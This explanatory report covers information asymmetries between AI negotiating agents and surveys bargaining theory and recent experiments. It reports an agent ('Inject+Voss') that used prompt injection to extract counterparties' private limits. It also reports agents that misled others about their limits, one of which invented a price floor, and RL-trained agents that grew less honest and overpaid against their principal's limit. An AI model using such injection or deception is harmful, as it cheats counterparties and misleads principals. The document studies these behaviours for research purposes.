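# Information asymmetries among AI agents from different developers

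## What AI agents can and cannot see of one another

An AI agent is a language model, together with its instructions and tools, that acts for someone without asking for approval of each step. Firms and consumers now use such agents to buy, sell, bid and bargain, and the agent at the other end may run on a different company's model. Each side then has relevant information that the other lacks, which economists call an information asymmetry. Their standard example is the used car, whose seller knows more about its faults than a buyer can learn by inspecting it. Most of the theory also applies to AI agents, but some of it needs extending because anyone can copy some language models and practice against the copy, which is impossible with a human dealer.

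*When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a research post from the software company Salesforce, describes a buyer who asks a personal AI assistant for a reliable sedan under $35,000. The assistant contacts three dealerships, each with a sales agent that has a pitch, product photos, reviews and a target margin. Suppose the assistant runs on OpenAI's GPT and one dealership's agent runs on Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic, which trained the models, are the developers. The buyer and the dealership are the principals, for whom the agents act, and each agent is the other's counterparty. An agent's mandate is what its principal has told it (goals, price limits, deadlines, permissions).

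Suppose the buyer would pay up to $35,000 for a car and the dealership would accept as little as $31,000. These are their reservation prices, and the $4,000 between them is the surplus, the gain to be divided if they trade. At a price of $33,000, each side gains $2,000. If the dealership's agent learned the buyer's limit, it could hold out for $34,800, leaving the buyer a gain of $200. The $1,800 the buyer would lose is an information rent, the extra gain a party gets because others do not know what it knows.

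### Where such agents already meet

PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI to negotiate binding contracts with suppliers, in volumes no human team could manage. The supplier's negotiator may still be a person.

Consumer shopping followed in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called Dots, in September, the same month Meta launched Muse, and Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet on October 21. By then people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Walmart opened its shop to outside agents the same day Claude Duet's preview came out. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced a gateway for these agents, profiles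 that let customers control them, and a set of terms.

Sellers also use agents. *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes retailers that put shopping agents on their own websites to avoid losing conversations with customers to a chatbot. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that Walmart had offered about 200,000 products for purchase inside ChatGPT, where shoppers bought at roughly a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's site. Walmart ended the pilot in favour of embedding its own assistant, Sparky, in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, so a retailer's agent now works inside another developer's assistant.

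*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, surveys what can go wrong when advanced AI agents interact. Groups of such agents were already trading million-dollar assets when it was written. The report sorts the failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should compete). It then lists seven risk factors behind these failures. The first is information asymmetries, which includes bargaining, deception and limits on communication. The other six are network effects, the pressures that select some agents over others, feedback between agents that adapt to one another, the difficulty of making credible commitments and earning trust, goals or abilities that appear only in a group,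 and new kinds of security threat.

Information asymmetries can cause problems even when nobody has bad intentions. Two agents with the same goal can fail because one lacks a fact, and an agent that serves its principal perfectly still has good reason to conceal a price limit, however capable models become. In February 2025, *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's post announcing the survey, still described most of the dynamics as yet to emerge. Thirteen months later, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) included "information asymmetry exploitation" among 15 simulated risks, defining it as an agent's use of privileged knowledge of a counterpart's constraints to set its offers and take as much of the surplus as it can.

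### What each side can observe

Huang and colleagues also give a compact notation for the problem. Each agent has a history, *h*, of its observations, the messages it has received and the actions it has taken. Its policy, *π*, turns that history into a probability for each possible next action. A fact about the present deal can affect what the agent does only if *h* contains some evidence of it. The buyer's agent therefore cannot tell whether the dealership's floor is $31,000 or $33,000 until it receives a message that distinguishes the two, while the dealership's agent can tell from the start.

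The car's condition is the fact in the car sale that has least to do with AI. The dealership has the service record, while the buyer's agent has a listing and whatever photos the dealership chose. This creates a risk of adverse selection, in which better-informed parties tend to trade only when the trade is bad for the less informed. A hidden dent is equally hidden from GPT and Claude, so it matters little here that agents come from different developers. It matters more for how agents respond to a presentation. Venkit and colleagues tested six models that read images as well as text, over 450 scenarios, and found that product photos and social media posts made sales persuasion about 17% more effective than text alone. A seller can tailor its pictures to the models it expects to meet, and the buyer can't easily tell when it has.

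An agent's mandate is private by default, since it sits in instructions that the counterparty cannot read. Walmart's profiles are an exception. Customers can let an agent buy on its own up to a limit of, say, $50, $100 or $200, but they set that limit in their Walmart account, so the seller holds part of the buyer's mandate. A spending cap is not a reservation price for any one item, but it would still help a seller that negotiated prices. The retailer may even know the buyer better than the buyer's own agent does. *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the gateway helps customers buy their usual brands without giving the agent their personal information or purchase history, which protects their privacy but leaves the retailer as the only side with a record of their habits.

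Agents know less about one another's mandates when they come from different developers, because each developer keeps its agents' instructions in its own systems and a counterparty has no common place to check even the parts that would be harmless to share. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic has explored a signed document in which the user confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a document could in principle prove an agent's authority to buy without revealing its price limit.

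The firm behind an agent knows which model and version it runs on, but the counterparty usually has to guess. The agent's brand may not reveal the model, because some providers build on other companies' models. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes providers that customise others' models, such as Decagon, Harvey and Sierra, from those that build their own, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that most do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. It found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. But nearly all of the 30 agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so the counterparty can guess from a short list, and model identification (working out the model from what an agent says or does) can shorten it further.

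Knowing which model an agent uses reveals less than seeing its weights and system prompt would. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds, and the system prompt is the set of instructions that the firm running the agent places before every conversation. With a closed model such as GPT or Claude, only the developer controls the weights, and even the agent's own principal cannot inspect them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, including the counterparty. When one side uses an open model and the other a closed one, the side with the closed model can rehearse against a copy of the other's model, but the other side cannot do the same. The system prompt stays private in both cases unless it leaks or the firm shows it. Shahidi and colleagues make the same point about agents that users bring to a shopping site themselves, since the site can see only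 as much of the agents' programming as is shared with it. To close such gaps without publishing everything, a firm could offer attestation, which is technical evidence that lets a counterparty check a claim about an agent, such as which program it runs.

Training adds a difference that is harder to document. A developer learns how its own models bargain by training and testing them, but it sees a rival's models only from outside. Hammond and colleagues complained that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although those systems will soon interact. Experimenters distinguish self-play, in which a model faces a copy of itself, from cross-play, in which it faces a different model. An agent that meets a copy can use its own habits as a rough guide to the other's, at least where their instructions are similar. That guide fails when the other agent comes from a different developer. According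 to 凤凰网, Anthropic is studying what norms should govern negotiation between models and how suspicious an agent should be of an AI counterparty. Other developers may settle these questions differently, and a negotiating agent will not know what they decided.

An agent's past behaviour would be useful evidence if it were easier to see. A dealership has reviews and a street address, but an agent can come back tomorrow with an empty memory and a new account. Shahidi and colleagues note that a person banned from a platform can also open more accounts. The companies in the middle have the best records. Walmart's profiles, for example, list an agent's purchases separately from its owner's, which gives the retailer a history of that agent that no other shop has. Developers may keep logs as well. If both agents in the car sale ran on Claude, Anthropic could in principle, privacy rules permitting,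 compare the private reasoning on both sides of a deal that went wrong. If one ran on GPT and the other on Claude, each developer would have at most its own agent's reasoning.

Agents can also differ in what they know about the market around a deal, where when they learn a fact matters as much as the fact itself. An agent that last checked a price an hour ago does not know that it changed ten minutes ago. A platform's own agents get what Shahidi and colleagues call privileged signals, while outside agents risk slower or poorer access. Access can also depend directly on who built the agent. The Straits Times reports that Amazon blocked Muse from its site in September 2026 and has moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI, while promoting its own Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me. A buyer whose agent cannot see Amazon's prices knows less about the alternatives when bargaining elsewhere.

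### Hidden information, hidden action and skill

Economists divide what one party cannot see into two kinds. Hidden information is a fact that one party already knows when dealing starts, such as the dealership's floor price or an old accident. Hidden action is something one party does that the other cannot observe, such as whether the dealership replaced the brakes as promised. A buyer wants disclosure or an inspection before signing to guard against hidden information, and monitoring afterwards or a payment that depends on the result to guard against hidden action.

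Hidden action also arises between a principal and its own agent. In the Salesforce scenario, the assistant recommends a Tesla Model 3 instead of the sedan its owner wanted, and the owner has not seen the conversation that led to this. Reading the log might not show the owner why. Venkit and colleagues ran 4,400 simulations on several frontier models, including GPT-4o, in which one or two persuader agents posted to networks of 18 to 42 nodes. The agents acknowledged a change of mind in fewer than 0.2% of their messages, although separate probes showed that their choices had shifted.

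Both kinds of hiddenness are distinct from differences in skill, since a stronger model may get a better price from exactly the same facts. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, information falls under *h* and skill under *π*. An experiment can separate them by changing the model while keeping the facts fixed, or the facts while keeping the model fixed. Many claims about "informed" agents confuse the two.

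Venkit and colleagues had agents negotiate ten terms of a vehicle purchase, including price, warranty, trade-in and delivery date, and told some of them the other side's top priorities. These agents could identify what the counterparty cared about with over 70% accuracy but made little use of this knowledge. A seller profits from knowing a buyer's preferences only by charging more for them, but these sellers conceded the preferred models, colours and interiors while final prices moved by less than $1,000. Sellers that knew the buyer's priorities ended up with worse outcomes than sellers that did not, and the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 22%.

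In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the agents traded well, but the market fell short mainly because they had not learned enough about the people they represented. In this experiment, a sequel to the company's Project Deal, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude about their tastes and sent a Claude agent to trade for them. Claude ran both sides of every deal, so the result does not cover trades between agents from different developers. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% expected by chance. Skill still affected how each agent fared. When Anthropic re-ran the trading floors dozens of times with other models and instructions, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

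In live bargaining, a skilled agent can obtain facts it lacks. Researchers from MIT and Johns Hopkins ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and PYMNTS reports that one of the high performers was an agent called "Inject+Voss". It used prompt injection, text written so that another model treats it as an instruction, to trick opposing agents into revealing their private negotiating positions. Such an agent can start a negotiation knowing no more than its counterparty and learn the other side's limit within a few messages.

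## What private information is worth in a two-party bargain

An agent that learns its counterparty's limit gains only if it can use the knowledge to get a better price. The simplest case is a single final offer. Suppose giving up an item costs the seller nothing, and the buyer's reservation price is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. If they always traded, their combined gain would average $50.

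Suppose an item costs the seller nothing and the buyer's value for it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A seller that knows the buyer's value can charge a cent less and earn almost $50 on average, which is nearly all the gain from trade. A seller that doesn't know it has to choose one price, *p*, for every buyer. The chance of a sale is then (100 − *p*)/100, so the seller earns *p*(100 − *p*)/100 on average. This is highest at a price of $50, where the seller makes a sale half the time and earns $25 on average. Buyers who accept value the item at $75 on average and pay $50, so the buyer's average gain is $12.50, counting failed sales as zero. The remaining $12.50 is lost because buyers who value the item at less than $50 don't get it.

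Knowing the value is therefore worth $25 to the seller. Half of that is the $12.50 information rent that the buyer loses, and the other half comes from sales that would otherwise have failed.

### When both limits are private

Usually the buyer doesn't know the seller's limit either. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a procedure for this case, often called a double auction, in which each side submits a sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise there is no deal.

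Suppose the seller's cost *s* and the buyer's value *b* are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, the seller can ask 2*s*/3 + 1/4 while the buyer offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. The buyer's formula can be checked from the seller's asking prices, which are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. An offer of *p* in that range succeeds with probability 3/2 × (*p* − 1/4), and the average price when it succeeds is 3*p*/4 + 1/16. The buyer's expected gain is that probability times the difference between *b* and the average price, and it peaks at *p* = 2*b*/3 + 1/12. With a higher offer, the buyer would win more deals but pay too much for them.

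On a scale of $0 to $100, a seller with a cost of $20 asks $38.33 and a buyer with a value of $80 offers $61.67, so they trade at $50. With a cost of $40 and a value of $60, the seller asks $51.67 and the buyer offers $48.33, so they don't trade and lose a $20 gain. In general, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25. Seven in sixteen of the worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones. The possible gains average $16.67, and the equilibrium achieves $14.06 of that, or about 84%.

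### Why no procedure completes every good deal

A better bargaining procedure can't prevent every lost deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when a buyer and a seller bargain over one indivisible object, and each knows its own valuation but not the other's, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. They assumed that the valuations are independent, that both sides care only about their expected gain in money, that either side may stay out, and that no outsider adds money. Any valuation within each side's range must also be possible, and the ranges must overlap, so that it isn't certain in advance that a deal is worthwhile.

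The theorem covers haggling as well as sealed offers. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask both sides for their limits and then carry out the strategies they would have used. Neither side would gain by lying to this mediator, so it is enough to study procedures in which neither side gains by lying.

One such procedure charges the buyer the seller's reported cost and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. Your report affects whether you trade but not the price you pay or receive, so you have no reason to misreport your value or cost. But if the cost is $20 and the value is $80, the buyer pays $20 and the seller receives $80. Each gains $60 from a trade that creates only $60 in total, so the mediator has to supply the other $60. Entry fees can't cover this shortfall, because a buyer with a value of $0 expects no gain and would refuse to pay a fee, and the mediator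 can't tell that buyer from the others.

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) shows that any other procedure that completes every good deal and makes honesty worthwhile gives both sides the same expected gains, apart from a fixed fee or bonus. The shortfall is therefore unavoidable. In the uniform example, an outsider would have to contribute 1/6 on average, which equals the total expected gains from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that, in this example, no equilibrium of a voluntary, unsubsidised procedure beats the 84% of the sealed-offer equilibrium. A broker that maximises its own profit does worse for the traders, because it arranges a sale only when the gap is at least half the scale.

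The theorem has exceptions. If the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest possible cost, a fixed price between the two always works. A fixed price can also work when only a few values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's cost is 1 or 4, the buyer's value is 0 or 3, and a price of 2 allows the only worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that sufficiently risk-averse parties can trade efficiently despite their private information. The loss is also limited in many ordinary cases. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, finds that it is at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

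### Repeated offers

A seller whose $50 offer is refused would normally try a lower price. Cramton (1984), in *Two Papers on Sequential Bargaining*, objected that one-shot models make people walk away from gains that both sides can see. In the sealed-offer equilibrium, this happens in 7/32 of all cases, when the offers reveal a gain too small for the rules to allow a trade. Cramton argued that if the parties can keep talking, delay replaces the risk of no deal as the way buyers' values are revealed. Buyers with high values settle early because they lose most from delay, while buyers with low values hold out.

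A seller can sort buyers by cutting its price in steps, which economists call screening. Suppose half of all buyers would pay $100 and half would pay $40, and a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. The seller would like to ask $100 and then $40, but a $100 buyer who expects the cut will wait, because a $60 gain next round is worth $54 today. That buyer will therefore accept an opening price of at most $46. At that price the seller earns $41 on average, compared with $50 if it could commit to charging $100 and never selling to the others. If offers come faster, so that a dollar in the next round is worth 99 cents now, the opening price falls to $40.60.

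This erosion is known as the Coase conjecture. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that, at 10% annual interest, a seller that can change its price weekly opens at 4.2% of the highest possible value, or $4.20 instead of $50 in the original example. With daily offers, it opens at $1.63. By the same formula, a seller making one offer per second would open at about half a cent. The seller earns half its opening price on average, so even weekly offers reduce its average earnings from $25 to about $2.10.

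These figures assume that buyers respond only to the current price and ignore the seller's past behavior. In other equilibria, the seller starts near $50 and lowers its price very slowly, because buyers would take one hasty cut as a sign that the price was about to collapse. The seller's reputation for stubbornness then lets it keep the price high without a binding commitment.

Letting the buyer make offers too may not reveal its value, because a serious offer shows that the buyer's value is high, and the seller will use that to demand a higher price. Under the same assumption about buyers and some further ones, the buyer in the $0 to $100 example never makes a serious offer if rounds are less than 21 months apart.

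In signalling, unlike screening, the informed party chooses a delay to prove its position. Ausubel and colleagues describe a model by Admati and Perry in which a buyer can break off talks for a period it chooses. Suppose again that the buyer's value is either $100 or $40, that offers are otherwise rapid, and that the seller thinks $100 is likely. The high-value buyer pays about $50 at once. The low-value buyer gets a price of about $20, but only after a delay long enough to destroy 37.5% of the deal's value, since a shorter one would tempt the $100 buyer to copy it. Once the low-value buyer has chosen to wait, both sides know its value and would rather settle immediately, so the signal works only because the buyer can't reopen talks early.

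Strikes are the best-known real case. During the 1984 talks at GM Canada, one union leader thought a month-long strike might show that the company had no more to give, but a five-day strike would not. If long strikes show that a firm can't pay more, wages should be lower after longer strikes. The data fit this prediction only loosely. One study of American strikes found that wages were 3% lower for every 100 days of striking, while another found no significant relationship.

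### Patience and the power to hold out

When both sides know both limits, patience decides the price. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) studies two players who take turns proposing how to divide a surplus. Let *δ₁* be the value to the first player of getting a dollar one round later, and *δ₂* the same for the second. Each proposer offers the other a share worth exactly as much as waiting to propose in the next round. Let *x* be the first player's share when it proposes, and *y* the second player's share when it proposes. Then *x* = 1 − *δ₂y* and *y* = 1 − *δ₁x*, which gives *x* = (1 − *δ₂*)/(1 − *δ₁δ₂*).

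With *δ₁* = 0.99 and *δ₂* = 0.95, the first player gets 84% of the surplus. In the car sale, a dealership in that position would keep about $3,360 of the $4,000. Two equally patient players split the surplus almost evenly when offers come quickly. If each round costs a fixed amount instead, as it might for an agent that pays for computing by the message, a first proposer with the lower cost gets the whole surplus. Evidence from real markets supports at least the prediction that more patient players do better. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

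The value of private information also depends on how patient each party is and who can make offers. The table again uses the example of an item that costs the seller nothing and a buyer who values it at between $0 and $100, with the added assumption that the buyer knows the seller's cost.

| Who makes the offers | Seller knows the buyer's value | Seller does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes one final offer | $50 | $25 |
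| Both make rapid offers, equally patient | about $25 | close to $0, if buyers ignore the seller's record |
| Buyer makes one final offer | $0 | $0 |

*Seller's average earnings.*

A seller that knows the buyer would pay $80 benefits from that knowledge only to the extent that it can credibly refuse a lower price. If it asks for $79, the buyer can answer with $40, and if the seller would rather take $40 than start another round, its threat to refuse isn't credible. In the last row of the table, the seller can't credibly refuse, so it gains nothing from knowing the buyer's limit. A principal could make the refusal credible by forbidding its agent to accept less than $79, but only if the buyer believes the order exists, which is easier when one agent can read the other's program.

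### What changes when both sides are software

Software agents can exchange ten offers in a second, so a buyer loses almost nothing by refusing nine of them, and the refusals are almost no evidence of the buyer's value. A useful signal has to involve something that does cost money, such as a real pause or a principal's deadline. Differences in patience still matter at this speed. If delay costs one principal three times as much per day as the other, the more patient side gets about three quarters of a surplus that both can see.

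When both sides have private information, the theory sets an upper limit on the gains from trade but does not predict a single outcome. Ausubel and colleagues describe equilibria in which the chance of any trade falls towards zero as the time between offers shrinks. In these equilibria, a low-cost seller expects to gain almost nothing if it reveals its cost, so it imitates a high-cost seller unless high-cost sellers face extremely long delays. Other equilibria of the same game come close to the 84% achieved by the sealed-offer procedure. Two agents trained by different developers have no obvious way to settle on the same equilibrium.

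Nearly all the results above assume a common prior, meaning that both agents agree on how likely each possible limit is and know that they agree. Agents from different developers may start with different beliefs. Suppose the seller's agent learned about prices from different data and thinks buyers' values run up to $150. It asks $75, sells a quarter of the time instead of half, and earns $18.75 on average instead of $25. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) drops the assumption and lets each agent judge its prospects by its own beliefs. This makes the theory more realistic, but prediction then requires knowing both agents' beliefs.

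*Will AI Trade?* (2025) discusses a related result, the no-trade theorem. Rational agents with a common prior won't trade merely because they have different information, since each would infer from the other's offer that the other knows something. The theorem depends on the agents reaching equilibrium, which agents with limited computing power may not do.

An agent that departs from its equilibrium strategy can earn less. In the double auction, suppose a buyer's agent has learned to offer its true value of $80 while the seller follows its equilibrium strategy. The buyer's agent closes 82.5% of deals instead of 55%, but its expected gain drops from about $15.10 to $11.30. Current models make larger mistakes. When Bergemann and colleagues matched five frontier models against one another in spring 2026, some accepted deals that lost them money. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle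 and Cohen (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B in self-play. With all five models, the side that did not know the other's limit got the better price.

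## Whether language-model agents profit from knowing more

The uninformed side got the better price in a May 2026 experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, although theory usually favours a bargainer that alone knows both sides' price limits. Pairs of agents haggled over ten cheap household goods. For a kilogram of rice, the researchers randomly drew the seller's minimum from between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum from between $2.10 and $3.00, so there was always a price both could accept. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint, as in a double auction. Both earned nothing if they never reached a deal.

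The researchers varied who knew the other side's exact limit: both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither. An agent that didn't know the limit got the range instead. Each model played against itself in 80 negotiations per condition. In every condition, at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal, so the results are almost entirely about price.

When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took between 58% and 70% of the surplus, depending on the model. When only the buyer knew them, the seller took between 62% and 68%. The table directly measures how much an agent loses by knowing more, because the counterparty stays uninformed throughout and only the agent's own knowledge changes.

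| Model | Buyer's share, neither side informed | Buyer's share, only buyer informed | Seller's share, neither side informed | Seller's share, only seller informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7% | 31.8% | 47.3% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.7% | 35.1% | 45.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.0% | 36.9% | 51.0% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.0% | 33.4% | 56.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.4% | 34.5% | 59.6% | 41.7% |

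*Average share of the surplus, counting failed deals as zero.*

Every model did worse in both roles once it knew the other's limit. The loss ranged from 6 percentage points for the Qwen buyer to 21 for the Sonnet buyer.

This is odd, because an agent can always ignore a fact. Knowing more can hurt a bargainer if the other side finds out and changes its behavior, but here the uninformed agent's instructions didn't mention that the other side knew its limit. The conditions did differ slightly, because when neither agent was informed, the instructions told both of them that. The informed agents seem to have lost mainly because of how they bargained.

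### Why ignorance paid

Much of the gap was present from the first offers. An agent that has only a range typically opens about a fifth of the way in from the end that suits it. Suppose the rice seller's limit is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55. An uninformed buyer then opens at about $1.38, which the seller can't accept, while an informed seller asks for about $2.39 on average. The midpoint of those offers is $1.88, which would give the buyer 74% of the surplus. Both sides then make concessions, but the buyer keeps much of this advantage.

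Across the five models, 66% of uninformed buyers and 71% of uninformed sellers opened beyond the other side's limit. When both sides knew both limits, only 5% to 7% did. Informed agents facing an uninformed counterparty opened a little more modestly than agents did when both sides were informed, and they conceded more, possibly because knowing that a deal was possible made them more willing to settle. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed agent's position to a commitment. Not knowing the other side's limit, the agent presses a demand that the other side can't accept.

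The messages mattered less than the offers. Removing the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations cut the uninformed buyer's advantage by about half but barely changed the uninformed seller's.

The rules probably explain part of the result. The price is the midpoint of the bid and the ask, so a buyer who bids 20 cents less pays 10 cents less, as long as there is still a deal. The informed side also can't make a final offer, so an informed rice seller has to guess the next bid. If it expects the buyer to bid $2.10 in the last round, its best ask is exactly $2.10, and knowing that the buyer could pay $2.55 doesn't help.

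That could explain why informed agents gained little, but not why they did worse than agents with no information. An informed seller could have opened as high as an uninformed one. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tried alternating offers on a small scale and found a similar pattern, though they give no figures.

The price ranges may matter more than the order of offers. Because the buyer's range began where the seller's ended, a deal was always possible, which left an uninformed agent free to open aggressively. The range also gave it an extreme number to start from. The researchers didn't test wider or narrower ranges, so they can't separate these effects from a general tendency to bargain harder when uninformed. The reversal didn't appear with Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model, whose sellers came out ahead whichever side had the information.

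### Honesty and credulity

Informed agents bargained gently, but not because they were candid. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read the transcripts and rate how truthful each informed agent was about its own limit, from 0 for an outright lie to 4 for openness that hurt the agent's own interests. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 with every model, where 1 means misleading without technically lying. GPT-5.2 also rated how readily uninformed agents accepted claims they couldn't check. Uninformed agents averaged between 2.2 and 2.7, slightly more trusting than the neutral score of 2.

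In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could accept $1.32 for a loaf of bread told the buyer that it couldn't go below $2.30. The bread sold for $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus. A GPT-5.2 seller of bananas volunteered its true minimum of $1.20 and still sold them for $1.55, keeping 44% of the surplus.

Neither the two anecdotes nor the experiment as a whole can establish that lying is profitable, because each model played against a copy of itself. Whatever one copy gains the other loses, so each model averages about half of the surplus however much it misleads. Opus 4.7 was the least honest of the five models and earned no more than the others. Testing whether its dishonesty is profitable would require matching it against a different model.

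The scores also depend on the judge. On the same 640 negotiations, GPT-5.2 gave the lowest honesty score to 3% of the sellers it rated, GLM 5.2 (a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu) to 13%, and Claude Fable 5 to 25%. One of the researchers scored 20 negotiations by hand, and those scores matched Fable's exactly 56% of the time and GPT-5.2's only 27%. Informed agents still mislead, and Opus 4.7 still ranks last, when GLM 5.2 replaces GPT-5.2 as judge. The credulity finding is less certain, since GLM 5.2 rated uninformed buyers slightly below neutral for three of the five models.

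### What training for profit changes

General-purpose models may be too agreeable to use the information they have. Bergemann and colleagues blame some of the bad deals in their experiments on training that rewards fluency and agreeableness. If that is right, a firm could fix this by training its agent to make money.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They ran each experiment with two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit each update to the model.

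The buyer was trained in negotiations where it knew the seller's limit but the seller, an unchanged copy of the model, didn't know the buyer's. Prices fell by about 45% of the surplus. Training also made the information valuable. Before training, judging by the prices of completed deals, the model took about 34% of the surplus as a buyer when neither side knew the other's limit and 31% when only the buyer did. After training, it took 43% to 48% without the information and 65% to 72% with it. The theory's prediction held for this buyer, at least, but only in the situation it had practised.

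Training raised sellers' prices by 35% to 47% of the surplus when they knew the buyer's limit, and by about as much or more when they didn't. The CISPO seller's average deal price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers would on average have been better off walking away. Its deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points.

The agents became less honest after training, although nothing in the training score rewarded lying. In the condition they had trained in, the buyers' honesty scores dropped by about 0.35 points, and the sellers' by 0.44 with GRPO and 0.72 with CISPO. Honesty also fell and prices also shifted for goods costing up to $10,000, far outside the price range used in training.

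In another version, the researchers trained one model to play both buyer and seller. Before this training, a buyer with a limit of $6.17 for a bag of salt paid $5.84. Afterwards, with the same limits, it paid $6.50, which was above its maximum. The seller opened at $7.00 while talking about a fair price that would benefit both parties, and someone reading only the messages would have noticed little change. Friendly talk also seems to have helped the CISPO seller. When it didn't know the buyer's limit, its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5% after the researchers removed the messages.

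The model trained in both roles reached deals with its copy that favoured the seller instead of splitting the surplus evenly. It also closed fewer deals, so some of the gains from trade were lost. A firm that trains an agent only against itself may get one that fails to close deals that would benefit both sides.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a tougher bargainer. In April 2026, Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters to bargain through alternating offers, with each side's limit kept private. They first had the models imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led them to close fewer deals. After reinforcement learning against a fixed frontier model, the models closed more deals but lost some of the gain in surplus. The researchers attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish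 a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance.

### When the private fact is a priority

A list of the other side's priorities is harder to profit from than a price limit, because the agent has to arrange an exchange.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, May 2026) gives the detailed results of the ten-term car negotiation that the Salesforce post summarised. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B played both sides in 100 negotiations under each of four conditions, and the researchers repeated the work with DeepSeek-R1. Informed agents received a list that ranked the counterparty's priorities as critical, important or flexible. The researchers scored each side's result from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract.

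Neither the seller nor the buyer clearly profited from seeing the other's list. Giving the seller the buyer's list lowered the seller's average score from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller's loss is under two standard errors and could be chance, but the buyer's gain is probably real. Giving the buyer the seller's list raised the buyer's score by 0.016, which could also be chance.

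The Salesforce post reported that the agents had understood the lists. One buyer identified the seller's three most important terms before anyone had made an offer. But when an agent conceded something it thought the other side wanted, it typically gained nothing on its own priorities in the same offer. In the one-sided conditions, the informed agent tended to get the least in return.

Sellers gave way more often than buyers. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. The buyer's list shows such a seller what to concede. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

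Cosentino and colleagues tried to improve negotiations by instructing both agents to name something they would give, something they wanted in return and a concrete package before each offer. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the agreements were no more efficient. The individual proposals made sense, but the agents didn't build on one another's packages from turn to turn.

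### A supplier that used what it knew

There is less evidence that an informed agent will exploit its counterparty. In March 2026, Huang and colleagues tested bargaining between a supplier with a cost of $40 and a purchaser that would pay up to $120. In a second version, the supplier's cost was $70 and the purchaser's limit was $150. The agents had ten rounds, the supplier spoke first in each, and they traded only if their prices matched.

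The researchers first gave the supplier a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry. They then confirmed this and added that the purchaser had no other supplier. Finally, they disclosed the purchaser's exact budget. With all of this information, the supplier's share of the surplus reached 56% in the first version (a price of about $85) and 68% in the second (about $124).

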